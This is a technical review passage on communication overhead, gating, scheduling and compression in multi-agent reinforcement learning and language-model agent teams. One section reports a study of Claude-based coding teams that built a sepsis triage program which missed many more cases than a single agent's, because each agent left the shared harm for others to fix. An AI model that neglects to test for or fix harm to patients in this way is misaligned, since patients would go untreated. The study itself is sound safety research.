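Suppose a target is equally likely to be north or east. A sender sees where it is and sends a message to a receiver, and both agents earn a reward of 1 if the receiver goes to the right place. At first the sender sends "1" for 90% of northern targets and 10% of eastern ones, so a receiver that goes north on "1" earns 0.9 on average. If the sender's policy drifts until those figures are 30% and 70%, going north on "1" earns 0.3 on average.

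Simultaneous learning can also prevent the sender and receiver from ever agreeing on what a message means. If the sender uses "1" for north but the receiver takes it to mean east, they always fail. If both then switch to their best responses at the same moment, the sender uses "1" for east and the receiver takes it to mean north, so they still always fail. They would agree if only one of them switched.

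Replay buffers also keep messages whose meanings have since changed. In *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020), Ahilan and Dayan replace the received message in an old record with one that the sender's current policy would be more likely to send. HIRO relabels goals in a similar way, but to fit the receiver instead of the sender. Because an agent's messages can depend on those it has just received, the algorithm relabels the received messages first. The correction improved performance in cooperative and competitive tasks.

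Engineers can avoid much of this drift by fixing the meaning of messages in advance, for example by having robots send their coordinates. But the agents then can't invent a more useful code.

### Adding up the cost

The data that a team sends each second is

$$C = M \times b \times R \times f$$

where $M$ is the number of messages in a round, $b$ the size of each message, $R$ the number of rounds in each exchange, and $f$ the number of exchanges per second. Suppose 64 robots broadcast messages of 128 bytes to one another, in two rounds, ten times a second. They send $4{,}032 \times 128 \times 2 \times 10$ bytes, or about 10 megabytes, each second. For language models, tokens are the natural unit of size, and agents also need computing time to write and read them.

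Delay must be measured separately from message size, because a small message can still arrive too late. If each round takes $h$ hops between agents and each hop takes time $\tau$, an exchange of $R$ rounds takes at least $R \times h \times \tau$.

Costs during training and execution also need separate accounts, because a method can be expensive in one and free in the other.

| System | Messages during training | Messages during execution |
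|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | None | None |
| CTDE | Every agent's data, to the trainer | None |
| The one-two-four hierarchy | Signals, observations and rewards between levels | Signals and observations between levels |
| Language models with fixed weights | None | All the text that agents exchange |

Communication overhead from training stops when training ends, but overhead from execution continues for as long as the team works. A team that trains for a million steps and then runs at ten steps a second takes another million steps in about 28 hours. *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication Constraints* (2026) bounds the number of communication rounds that learners need during training when they update several times between exchanges.

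Real networks impose further limits. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (2026) lists short range, limited bandwidth, noise and lost messages, and finds that researchers have yet to account fully for the last two. Agents with a short range can pass information on over several rounds, which increases $R$. Sending everything through a central agent avoids these rounds, but that agent must then handle the whole team's observations. Agents can also learn when to stay silent and how to compress what they send, which reduces $M$, $b$ and $f$.

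### A broadcast compared with a tree

The following comparison is our own calculation. If 64 agents each send a message to every other agent, they send $64 \times 63 = 4{,}032$ messages a round. If the same agents are instead at the bottom of a tree in which every manager has four subordinates, there are 16 managers above them, four above those and one at the top, connected by $64 + 16 + 4 = 84$ links. Sending one message up and one down each link takes 168 messages.

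Agents at the upper levels can also communicate less often. If each level of links is used half as often as the one below, the bottom links carry 128 messages per step, the middle links an average of 16 and the top links an average of 2. The total falls only to 146, because the bottom links carry most of the messages.

| Agents at the bottom | Broadcast | Tree, full pass every step | Tree, upper levels slower | Hops up and down the tree |
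|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 240 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 64 | 4,032 | 168 | 146 | 6 |
| 256 | 65,280 | 680 | 585 | 8 |

A broadcast takes one hop regardless of the number of agents. With 64 agents and 20 milliseconds per hop, a broadcast takes 20 milliseconds, while a full pass through the tree takes six hops, or 120 milliseconds. A robot moving at two metres a second travels 24 centimetres in those 120 milliseconds. The delay is longer when a message has to wait for an upper level that sends messages only every fourth step. The tree also needs 21 managers, and if one of the four just below the top fails, 16 agents lose contact with the rest.

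The tree saves data only if managers summarise. If every agent needed every other agent's full report, the links would carry 5,376 reports per pass, which is more than the broadcast. A tree therefore suits tasks where a short summary, such as the number of robots in each area, is enough. It suits collision avoidance less well, because two robots about to collide need each other's exact positions immediately.

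The comparison also depends on the hardware. One radio transmission can reach every agent in range, so all 64 agents may be able to broadcast with only 64 transmissions, though each still has to process 63 messages. A manager in the tree receives at most five messages in a full pass.

### Agreeing on a critic over a network

Agents can also use messages to replace part of a central trainer. In *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) consider agents that receive different rewards and each see only their own. The aim is to maximise the long-run average of all the agents' rewards. An agent that trained its critic only on its own rewards would learn to maximise those instead.

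In *consensus learning*, neighbours repeatedly average their critics, which spreads information about rewards through the network. At each step, agent $i$ does the following:

1. It observes its reward $r_i$, the new state $s'$ and the new joint action $\mathbf{a}'$, and computes its critic's error:

$$\delta_i = r_i - \mu_i + Q(s', \mathbf{a}'; \omega_i) - Q(s, \mathbf{a}; \omega_i)$$

Here $\omega_i$ are the critic's parameters and $\mu_i$ is a running average of the agent's own rewards.

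2. It adjusts its critic to reduce the error, which gives new parameters $\tilde\omega_i$.
3. It updates its policy, using the critic's value minus a counterfactual baseline, as in COMA.
4. It sends $\tilde\omega_i$ to its neighbours and replaces its own parameters with a weighted average:

$$\omega_i \leftarrow \sum_j c_{ij}\, \tilde\omega_j$$

Agents can set these weights using local information. In one common scheme, two neighbours with $d_i$ and $d_j$ links give each other's parameters a weight of $1/(1 + \max(d_i, d_j))$, and each agent gives its own parameters the remaining weight. Suppose three robots are connected in a line and only the first has earned a reward, so one critic parameter is 9 for the first robot and 0 for the other two. Every link has a weight of one third. After one round of averaging, the values are 6, 3 and 0. After two, they are 5, 3 and 1, so the third robot's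 critic now reflects a reward that only the first robot received. With more rounds, all three values approach the average, 3.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the policies stay fixed, all the critics converge with probability 1 to the same estimate of the team's value. Because the actors learn more slowly than the critics, the policies also converge, by the two-timescale argument. If the critics' approximation error is small, the policies end up close to a local optimum, which may still be a poor equilibrium. These results hold even if links fail at random, as long as the network is connected on average. But the proof covers only critics that are linear in fixed features. With neural networks, this kind of value learning may fail to converge even for a single agent.

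At each update, every agent sends one message to each neighbour, containing $K$ numbers if the critic has $K$ parameters. With 64 agents in a ring, 1,000 parameters and four bytes per parameter, the team sends 128 messages totalling 512 kilobytes per step, or 512 gigabytes over a million steps. A neural critic with 90,000 weights would need 46 megabytes per step. The agents never send their rewards or policies, which could make the method acceptable to companies that want to keep both private.

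A sparse network sends fewer messages per round but needs more rounds. By this report's own calculation, the differences between critics that shrink most slowly in the 64-agent ring take about 216 rounds to halve, which requires about 27,600 messages. If every agent sent its parameters to every other, one round of 4,032 messages would make all the critics identical. The ring is still attractive if the agents can't reach one another directly or can't handle 63 messages at once.

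The method also assumes that every agent observes the full state and the joint action. If agents had to learn these from messages, they would need something close to the broadcast in addition to exchanging critic parameters. Consensus therefore solves the problem of private rewards but not partial views. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) extends critic parameter sharing to MADDPG, for tasks with continuous actions in both cooperative and competitive settings.

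### Overhead in teams of language models

Recent measurements of communication overhead come from teams of language models that coordinated with their weights fixed. Because the agents weren't learning, the results apply only to execution. Training such a team adds further overhead and makes the agents' behaviour non-stationary again.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. *Independent* agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs. In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator directs sub-agents. In a *decentralised* team, all the agents debate with one another. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator and some direct exchange between sub-agents. The study tested 260 configurations across six benchmarks and nine models from three companies, with the same prompts, tools and total reasoning-token budget.

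| Arrangement | Average turns | Extra turns | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | – | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

Splitting the work without communication reduced success by almost ten percentage points. Teams that communicated recovered nearly all of this loss, but they did no better than one agent on average and took at least three and a half times as many turns. Kim and colleagues sometimes describe the overhead as messages or tokens, but their figures match the number of turns.

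The averages hide large differences between tasks. In financial analysis, a centralised team raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings and assessed operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a planning test based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. One agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. Their messages supplied no hidden information and used tokens that the agents needed for planning.

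To describe how the number of turns $T$ grows with the number of agents $n$, Kim and colleagues fit

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

By this formula, going from three agents to six nearly triples the turns, from about 24 to 69. But the main experiments used at most four agents, and the formula is fitted to averages for the different architectures. At three agents, independent teams took 11.4 turns and decentralised ones 26.1, so the formula partly reflects how the agents were connected, not just how many there were. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

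Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents start to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a software test where single agents averaged 52.2%, every kind of team did slightly worse. But a centralised team did 19% worse on command-line tasks where single agents averaged only 34.4%, so a low single-agent score doesn't guarantee a gain. The statistical evidence for the threshold is weak, because the effect behind it loses significance after a correction for having only six benchmarks. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier. If the threshold holds, stronger models will exceed it on more tasks and benefit less from such teams.

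A single agent may still not have room for all the data. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, test this case by giving each agent only a slice of the input, so the team can't succeed without communicating. Their 1,620 experiments cover 30 tasks, three open-weight models, teams of 2 to 100 agents, and three ways to communicate (direct messages, broadcasts and shared files). As a baseline, they gave one agent the whole input. The table shows success rates for GPT-OSS-120B, first for the single agent, then for the team.

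| Team size | Combining results, such as finding a maximum | Passing results along a line | Reorganising everything, such as sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97%, 82% | 90%, 62% | 80%, 41% |
| 10 | 77%, 51% | 73%, 22% | 60%, 9% |
| 50 | 33%, 18% | 30%, 6% | 27%, 0% |
| 100 | 20%, 10% | 13%, 5% | 10%, 0% |

The total input grew with team size, so the single agent also did worse in the rows for larger teams, but it still beat the team in every row. The strongest model tested, DeepSeek-V3.1, fell from 61% success with two agents to 18% with 100, while the tokens its teams generated per round rose about 90-fold. In its 100-agent teams, each agent had 99 peers but sent an average of only about 14 messages over the whole task.

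Liu and colleagues' classification of about 300 runs only partly supports their conclusion that the agents communicate well but fail to combine what they learn. In 29% of the runs, an agent had all the data and still computed the wrong answer. In 37%, agents answered before they had gathered enough information, including one that had contacted only 28 of 100 agents. In 30%, the agents didn't agree on an answer. These categories overlap, but they suggest that deciding when to stop asking was at least as difficult as doing the calculation. Agents often chose a sensible pattern of communication, such as sending all their results to one agent to find a maximum. But on the hardest tasks, that agent received more data than it could process, and performance fell.

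In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied the number of software development agents from 1 to 32 on eight web applications. Tokens per agent fell to a minimum at around eight agents and then rose. Wu et al. call this the optimal size, but total tokens increased throughout. For example, if one agent used 100,000 tokens and eight used 50,000 each, tokens per agent would halve while the total quadrupled. The scaling test didn't measure quality, so it can't identify the best team size. Token counts also don't separate communication from the work itself.

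Wu and colleagues then tested a team in which specialists communicate mainly through a coordinator. With 32 agents, this takes about 31 links, compared with 496 if every pair can talk. The team completed 84% of the required functions, while MetaGPT, an existing multi-agent system, completed 51%. It made 10 model calls to MetaGPT's 15, but used four times as many tokens and took 136 seconds instead of 24, so counting calls alone would have made it look more efficient than MetaGPT. In a comparison with Claude Code, a single coding agent, the team completed 86% and Claude Code 82%. Their token use was similar, but the team took about a third longer. These tests didn't vary the team's size, so they don't show that the design scales better.

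### A group chat or a named lead

Agents can also share plenty of information and still leave a problem for someone else to fix. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the team built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible.

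A single agent given the same task usually put more weight on catching cases than the team did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7, and only one and five points with two less capable models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each agent leaves a shared problem to the others. The coders kept to their own modules and were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, notice that it was missing cases, or fix the problem if they did notice.

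They then tried several changes to the team. The table shows how many more percentage points of sepsis cases each version caught than the original team, across all five models. The last column shows how much of the gain remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

| Version | Gain | Gain left after accounting for these behaviours |
|---|---|---|
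| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The group chat let all nine agents raise problems with one another, but it didn't make anyone responsible for solving them. The chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models, but not reliably with the rest. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The safety lead was one of the eight coders, who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have helped in a different way, by making the coders more cautious within their own modules.

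The explanation is less certain than the improvement. Another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour after being told how each run had ended. This could have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them. In a second task, building a news recommender, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well. The lead and document together were again the most reliable remedy, while the group chat and the lead alone gave inconsistent results.

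## Sending fewer and smaller messages

Agents can learn to reduce communication overhead in several ways. A gate lets an agent skip messages that would add little, a scheduler limits which agents send or which links they use, and compression makes each message smaller.

### Whether to speak

Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, introduced IC3Net, a gated method that researchers still use for comparison. Each agent keeps a memory vector $h_i$, which also serves as its message. At each step:

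1. A small gate network reads agent $j$'s memory and gives the probability of sending. The agent draws $g_j = 1$ (send) or $g_j = 0$ (stay silent) for the next step.
2. Each agent receives a scaled sum of the messages that were sent, where $C$ is a learned matrix:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\, C \sum_{j \ne i} g_j h_j$$

3. It updates its memory from $c_i$ and its own observation, and picks an action.

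Sending is therefore one more action, and IC3Net learns it by REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method. In its simplest form the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(\log \pi(a_t) + \log f(g_t)\big)\, G_t\Big]$$

where $f(g_t)$ is the probability of the gate's choice and $G_t$ the agent's own reward from then on.

This loss does not penalize sending messages. When predators hunting a stationary prey shared the benefit of catching it, they kept their gates open almost all the time. When they competed, they sent messages early on, when this helped the search, and stopped after reaching the prey. Singh and colleagues suggest fixing the gate open in cooperative tasks because this speeds up training. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the gate stayed open in cooperative tests. A gate like this reduces a cooperative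 team's communication very little unless the loss penalizes messages.

*Event-Triggered Communication Network with Limited-Bandwidth Constraint for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) adds a penalty for sending messages. Its method, ETCNet, uses an event trigger, an idea from control engineering in which a device transmits only when something has changed enough since its last transmission. A gate decides whether an agent should send its current message by comparing it with the last one the agent sent. If the agent stays silent, its teammates keep using the old message, so a robot that is standing still can save bandwidth while its teammates still take it into account.

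Hu and colleagues first convert the channel's capacity into a maximum probability $p$ with which each agent may send. Ten agents have 90 directed links where five have 20, so doubling the team cuts $p$ to less than a quarter. The gate must then solve

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t g_t\Big] \le \frac{p}{1-\gamma}$$

They turn the limit into a price $\lambda$, so the gate trains on the reward $r_t - \lambda g_t$, and the price adjusts during training:

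$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\Big[V_g - \frac{p}{1-\gamma}\Big]\Big)$$

Here $V_g$ is the expected discounted number of messages. With $p = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 2. An agent that sends at every step has $V_g = 10$, so the penalty per message rises until some messages are no longer worth sending. The limit holds only on average, so ten agents that notice the same obstacle at once can still overload the channel.

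In the first stage of training, the agents learn their messages and actions with every gate open. In the second, the message and action networks stay fixed while the gates learn. This stops the messages from changing meaning while the gates train, but the agents never adapt their actions to receiving fewer messages.

Other triggers use a fixed threshold instead of a learned gate. *When to Communicate* (Kaman, 2026) lets agent $i$ send to agent $j$ when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their beliefs exceeds a set threshold, where a belief is a distribution over eight learned categories. With five predators on a 10 by 10 grid, IC3Net succeeded in 88.6% of hunts, more than Kaman's method did at any threshold. With ten predators on a 20 by 20 grid, the best of four thresholds raised success from 31% to 42%, but it shortened the average hunt by only 1.5 steps out of 75, which is within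 the variation between runs. An agent also needs its partner's belief to make the comparison, so the trigger itself depends on a message of eight numbers.

In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), an agent sends a message when its own uncertainty, measured by entropy, has changed by more than a threshold, so the trigger needs only local information. This rule could fail if new evidence moves an agent straight from near-certainty about one location to near-certainty about another, because its entropy would barely change and it would send nothing, even though its last message is now wrong. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes adaptive thresholds that rise when communication overhead is high and fall when coordination matters most.

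### Who speaks to whom

In SchedNet, a 2019 method, each agent's observation gets a weight, and the $k$ agents with the highest weights broadcast to the rest, as Hu and colleagues describe it. With ten agents and $k = 3$, the network carries 27 messages instead of the 90 it would carry if all ten broadcast. However, some part of the system must also compare all ten weights to pick the top three.

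TarMAC, also from 2019, uses *attention* to match senders with receivers. Zhang, Yu and Zhong (2025), in *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, fit it into a general framework along with several similar methods. In outline:

1. Agent $j$ sends a *signature* $k_j$, which describes the intended kind of recipient, and a *value* $v_j$, which holds the content.
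2. Agent $i$ computes a *query* $q_i$ from its own memory and scores each message by the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$.
3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds up the contents:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{l} e^{q_i \cdot k_l}}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

If three messages score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The agents may repeat the exchange before acting. In the framework of Zhang and colleagues the loss is

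$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{policy}} + w\, \ell_{\text{critic}}$$

with no separate term for communication. The agents learn signatures and queries only because well-aimed messages bring more reward.

These weights determine how much a receiver uses a message that has already arrived. A message with a weight of 0.11 takes as much bandwidth as one with 0.79, so Canesse and colleagues count TarMAC as using every link. Attention saves bandwidth only if agents can switch links off completely. GA-Comm first keeps or drops each link, then weights the ones that remain. MAGIC, from 2021, learns a directed graph of links that can change between rounds, yet Zhang and colleagues list it among the fully connected methods in their tests.

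Engineers can also let training settle on one sparse graph and keep it, as a version of CommFormer does. When Canesse and colleagues ran this version with half the links, its results were lower and more variable than those of the full graph. They left it out of a traffic task because the set of cars that need to coordinate changes with which cars are at the same junction.

### What to say

Once an agent has decided to send, it can still shorten the message. The *information bottleneck* gives this a precise aim, to keep what helps predict reward and discard the rest:

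$$\min\; I(S;M) - \beta\, I(M;R)$$

The mutual information $I(S;M)$ measures how much the message $M$ reveals about the observations $S$, and $I(M;R)$ measures how much it reveals about the reward $R$. IMAC applied the information bottleneck, which uses these two quantities, to multi-agent communication in 2020.

Duan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, limit information by adding noise. Their method builds on GACG, which learns a sparse graph of links:

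1. Each agent combines information from its neighbours in the graph into a short vector.
2. Two small networks turn each entry of the vector into a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$.
3. The agent draws a noisy value $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise, and uses it to estimate the value of its actions.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}} + \lambda_g \mathcal{L}_g + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, \overline{\text{KL}}, \qquad \text{KL} = \frac12 \sum_d \left(\frac{\sigma_d^2 + \mu_d^2}{\sigma_0^2} - 1 + \ln\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_d^2}\right)$$

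$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}}$ is the usual Q-learning error for the team, and $\mathcal{L}_g$ comes from GACG and encourages agents to form groups. The last term is the divergence of each vector from pure noise with spread $\sigma_0$, averaged over agents and steps. If $\sigma_0$ is 0.1, an entry with mean 0 and spread 0.1 has zero divergence and carries no information. An entry with spread 0.05 has a divergence of 0.8 if its mean is 0.1 and 4.8 if its mean is 0.3. Because the loss penalizes divergence, the agents learn to send strong signals only about things that improve the team's results.

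Duan and colleagues compared this with plain GACG on two StarCraft maps where a team controls eight units, with five runs each. The percentages in the headings are the vector's length relative to the observation's.

| Map | GACG, 30% | Variational, 10% | Variational, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 86.8% wins | 86.8% | 91.6% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 78.8% wins | 78.3% | 84.1% |

Agents using the shortest vectors, which are 83% shorter than GACG's, still won more battles than GACG. The benefit of the variational step depended on the graph. When every agent was connected to every other, the step made no difference on the first map and added two points on the second. Duan and colleagues' explanation is that each link in a sparse graph has to carry more of the important information.

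The 83% refers to entries in a vector, not bits sent over a network. The penalty applies after agents have combined their neighbours' information, so it doesn't directly measure what they send over each link. Duan and colleagues also switch the noise off during testing, and without it the penalty no longer limits how much detail each entry can carry.

*Quantisation* does give a count in bits, because the agent sends an entry number from a shared list. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, combine it with a gate and a bottleneck. An agent whose gate opens encodes its observation as 64 numbers, finds the nearest of 16 vectors in a learned *codebook*, and sends that vector's position in the list. This takes 4 bits, whereas 64 numbers of 32 bits each would take 2,048. The receiver looks up the vector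 in its own copy. The loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{VQ}} + 0.01\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{IB}} + 0.001\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{gate}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the discounted reward with its sign reversed. The reward already includes a charge of 0.1 per message.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VQ}}$ pulls the encoded observation and its nearest codebook vector towards each other, so that little is lost in rounding.
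- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{IB}}$ penalises detail in the encoding, as in Duan and colleagues' method, and rewards encodings that predict the reward.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gate}}$ is 0.001 times the sum of the agents' probabilities of sending.

With four agents, the last term adds at most four millionths to the loss. Farooq and Iqbal report that this term alone cut traffic from 2,891 to 1,090 bits per episode, which is hard to explain with such a small weight.

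### One round or two

Agents that exchange messages twice before acting can respond to what they have just heard, but they send about twice as much. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this is worthwhile with three measures of efficiency:

$$\text{IEI} = \frac{H}{S}, \qquad \text{SEI} = \frac{\xi}{S}, \qquad \text{TEI} = \frac{S}{C}$$

$S$ is the success rate, $H$ the average entropy of the messages, $\xi$ the average similarity between different agents' messages, and $C$ the number of messages. Low values of the first two mean compact and varied messages, and a high value of the third means more success per message. They then added the first two to the training loss:

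$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{policy}} + w\,\ell_{\text{critic}} + w_1\,\text{IEI} + w_2\,\text{SEI}$$

In practice, $H$ and $\xi$ are multiplied by $1 - 0.5S$ instead of divided by $S$, because division would produce very large penalties early in training, when success is rare.

The test was Traffic Junction, where five cars that can't see one another cross an intersection by choosing when to go or brake. The table gives success rates, with TEI in units of $10^{-7}$ in brackets.

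| Method | One round | Two rounds | One round, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 72% (8.8) | 99% (6.7) | 99% (13.5) |
| GA-Comm | 96% (12.4) | 95% (6.2) | 99% (12.7) |
| TarMAC | 79% (8.1) | 97% (5.0) | 95% (9.9) |
| MAGIC | 89% (10.9) | 100% (6.6) | 100% (12.2) |
| IC3Net | 88% (12.4) | 88% (6.4) | 100% (14.5) |

A second round of communication helped CommNet and TarMAC a lot, MAGIC somewhat, and the other two hardly at all. One round with the new loss did about as well as two without it. Zhang and colleagues didn't try the new loss with two rounds, and the task is small, so harder problems may still need a second round.

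The measures also need careful interpretation. CommNet's agents always send to everyone, so most of the rise in its TEI comes from fewer collisions rather than fewer messages. Because TEI is a ratio, a team that succeeds half the time with 100 messages scores higher than one that succeeds 99% of the time with 250, even though the second team would be better for cars at a junction. $H$ treats the entries of a single message as probabilities, so messages of the same length can have different entropies. A message of four equal numbers has an entropy of 2 bits, while a message of four numbers dominated by a single large one has an entropy near zero.

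### Reading a bandwidth saving

Farooq and Iqbal report a 181.8% improvement in performance and a 71.4% reduction in bandwidth on a search-and-rescue task. The task has four agents on a 20 by 20 grid, each of which sees a 5 by 5 area, and they ran each method eight times.

| Method | Success | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 13.8% | 0 |
| Fixed schedule | 26.5% | 850 |
| Attention | 31.5% | 2,200 |
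| Full communication | 35.2% | 2,800 |
| Gate, bottleneck and quantisation | 38.8% | 800 |

The two headline figures use different baselines. The 181.8% is relative to no communication, and full communication also improves on that baseline by 155%. The 71.4% is relative to full communication, but the method's success rate is only 3.6 percentage points higher than full communication's, or 2.7 when the full-communication agents have networks of the same size. The fixed schedule is the most useful comparison because it sends about as many bits as the method. The method's advantage over it is 12 points, which suggests that the timing and content of messages matter a lot.

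It is also unclear how full communication used only 2,800 bits. At 4 bits each, 800 bits are 200 messages, or 50 per agent, so an average episode must last at least 50 steps. Over 50 steps, four agents sharing their complete 5 by 5 views would send 5,000 bits, even at one bit per cell. If the true figure for full communication is higher than 2,800, the saving is larger than Farooq and Iqbal report.

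Real networks also add a header to each message. If the header takes 160 bits, cutting the content from 64 bits to 4, a 94% reduction, shrinks the whole transmission by only 27%. Sending half as many messages would cut the total by 50%. The number of messages may therefore predict the load on a radio network better than the number of content bits, especially when messages are already short.

A single result also doesn't show how a method performs with less bandwidth. When Farooq and Iqbal raised the gate's threshold so that agents sent less, success fell to 32.1% at 450 bits and 18.9% at 200, not far above the rate with no messages. Plotting success against bandwidth shows this drop. They summarise their curve by the area under it, 0.198 against 0.142 for the fixed schedule, and describe their method as better across the whole range. But by their count, it had the higher success rate at 87%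 of the budgets compared, so an engineer with a particular budget should check that part of the curve.

Savings measured with one team size may not hold for another. Between separately trained teams of two and eight agents, traffic rose from 421 to 2,101 bits and the success rate fell from 45.2% to 31.8%.

### Short messages without a smaller policy

IC3Net uses the same vector as an agent's memory and its message, so shrinking the message from 64 numbers to four would leave the agent only four numbers for its own decisions. Some of the drop in performance that researchers attribute to limited bandwidth may come from this smaller memory. In SLIM, a method by Canesse and colleagues, each agent keeps a full-sized encoding of its observation and sends a separate, much shorter version. An attention network combines the messages the agent receives and, in some tasks, a store of earlier ones. The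 agents train on PPO's usual loss plus a value network's error, and engineers set the message size directly.

To compare methods fairly, Canesse and colleagues give each one the same budget $\beta$:

$$\sigma \times k \times d \le \beta$$

where $\sigma$ is the share of the team each agent sends to, $k$ the number of rounds and $d$ the amount of numbers in a message. Sending eight numbers to everyone once uses a budget of 8, as does sending eight numbers to half the team twice. The budget leaves out headers, delay and the precision of each number.

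With a budget of 64, SLIM succeeded 97.2% of the time in the harder Traffic Junction task, against 96.0% for CommFormer and 80.6% for IC3Net. As the budget shrank towards 1, the other methods generally got much worse, while SLIM got only slightly worse. In a task where 20 agents steer to their own goals without seeing each other, SLIM earned 0.95 and TarMAC 0.02. These results support separating the message from the policy, but they don't isolate the effect of that separation. TarMAC already separates the two, although its messages arrive one step late. SLIM also differs from most of its competitors in its attention network and training algorithm. The only part of SLIM that Canesse and colleagues removed to measure its contribution was the store of earlier messages.

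They also trained a new team for every budget, so their curve helps an engineer who knows the bandwidth in advance. It doesn't show how a trained team would perform if its robots drove behind a wall and lost half their bandwidth.

Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth*, tested that situation. Three agents inspect objects on a 50 by 50 grid and send messages of 32 numbers, but only the first part of each message arrives. An agent should therefore put the most important information first. Their method, AH-VIB, generates the numbers one at a time, each depending on those before it, and trains on

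$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-Q_{\text{full}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{VIB}} + \lambda \max(0,\, Q_{\text{full}} - Q_k)\big]$$

$Q_{\text{full}}$ is a central critic's estimate of the team's return when complete messages arrive, and $Q_k$ is its estimate when only the first $k$ numbers of each message arrive. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VIB}}$ is a noise penalty like the one Duan and colleagues use, and $\beta$ here is its weight, not a bandwidth budget. The last term penalises messages that lose much of their value when cut short. It treats $Q_{\text{full}}$ as fixed, so the agents can't reduce the penalty by making complete messages worse.

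During training, 30% of each message arrived on average, and the share exceeded 75% in only about three of the 2,500 episodes. Vindbjerg and colleagues then tested fixed shares. At 25%, AH-VIB's average return was −0.2, compared with −6.2 for a bottleneck without the ordering. AH-VIB also did best at 10%. When complete messages arrived, CommNet did slightly better than AH-VIB, with −0.1 against −0.4.

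More bandwidth did not always help. MADDPG's return was −5.4 when 10% of each message arrived and −13.7 when 75% did. Its agents had almost never received the later numbers in each message during training, so they had little chance to learn to use them. The exact figures are uncertain because returns varied widely between episodes and each method had only three training runs. But a team trained on a poor connection may not benefit from a better one. Bandwidth also stayed constant within each episode, which is easier to handle than an intermittent connection.

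Farooq and Iqbal's agents kept 85% of their usual performance when a fifth of messages were lost, and 85% to 92% when messages were delayed by 50 to 200 milliseconds.

### The central trainer remains

Researchers often call these methods decentralised, and during use that is accurate. Training is a different matter.

| Method | What training brings together |
|---|---|
| IC3Net | One network shared by all agents, and gradients that pass through messages |
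| ETCNet | Shared networks, and critics that see every observation |
| Zhang and colleagues' framework | A central critic, and a controller that picks the links |
| Duan and colleagues | A network that combines all agents' values, using the full state |
| Farooq and Iqbal | One shared policy and the team's reward |
| SLIM | A value network that takes in every agent's encoded observation |
| AH-VIB | A critic that takes in all observations, actions and messages |

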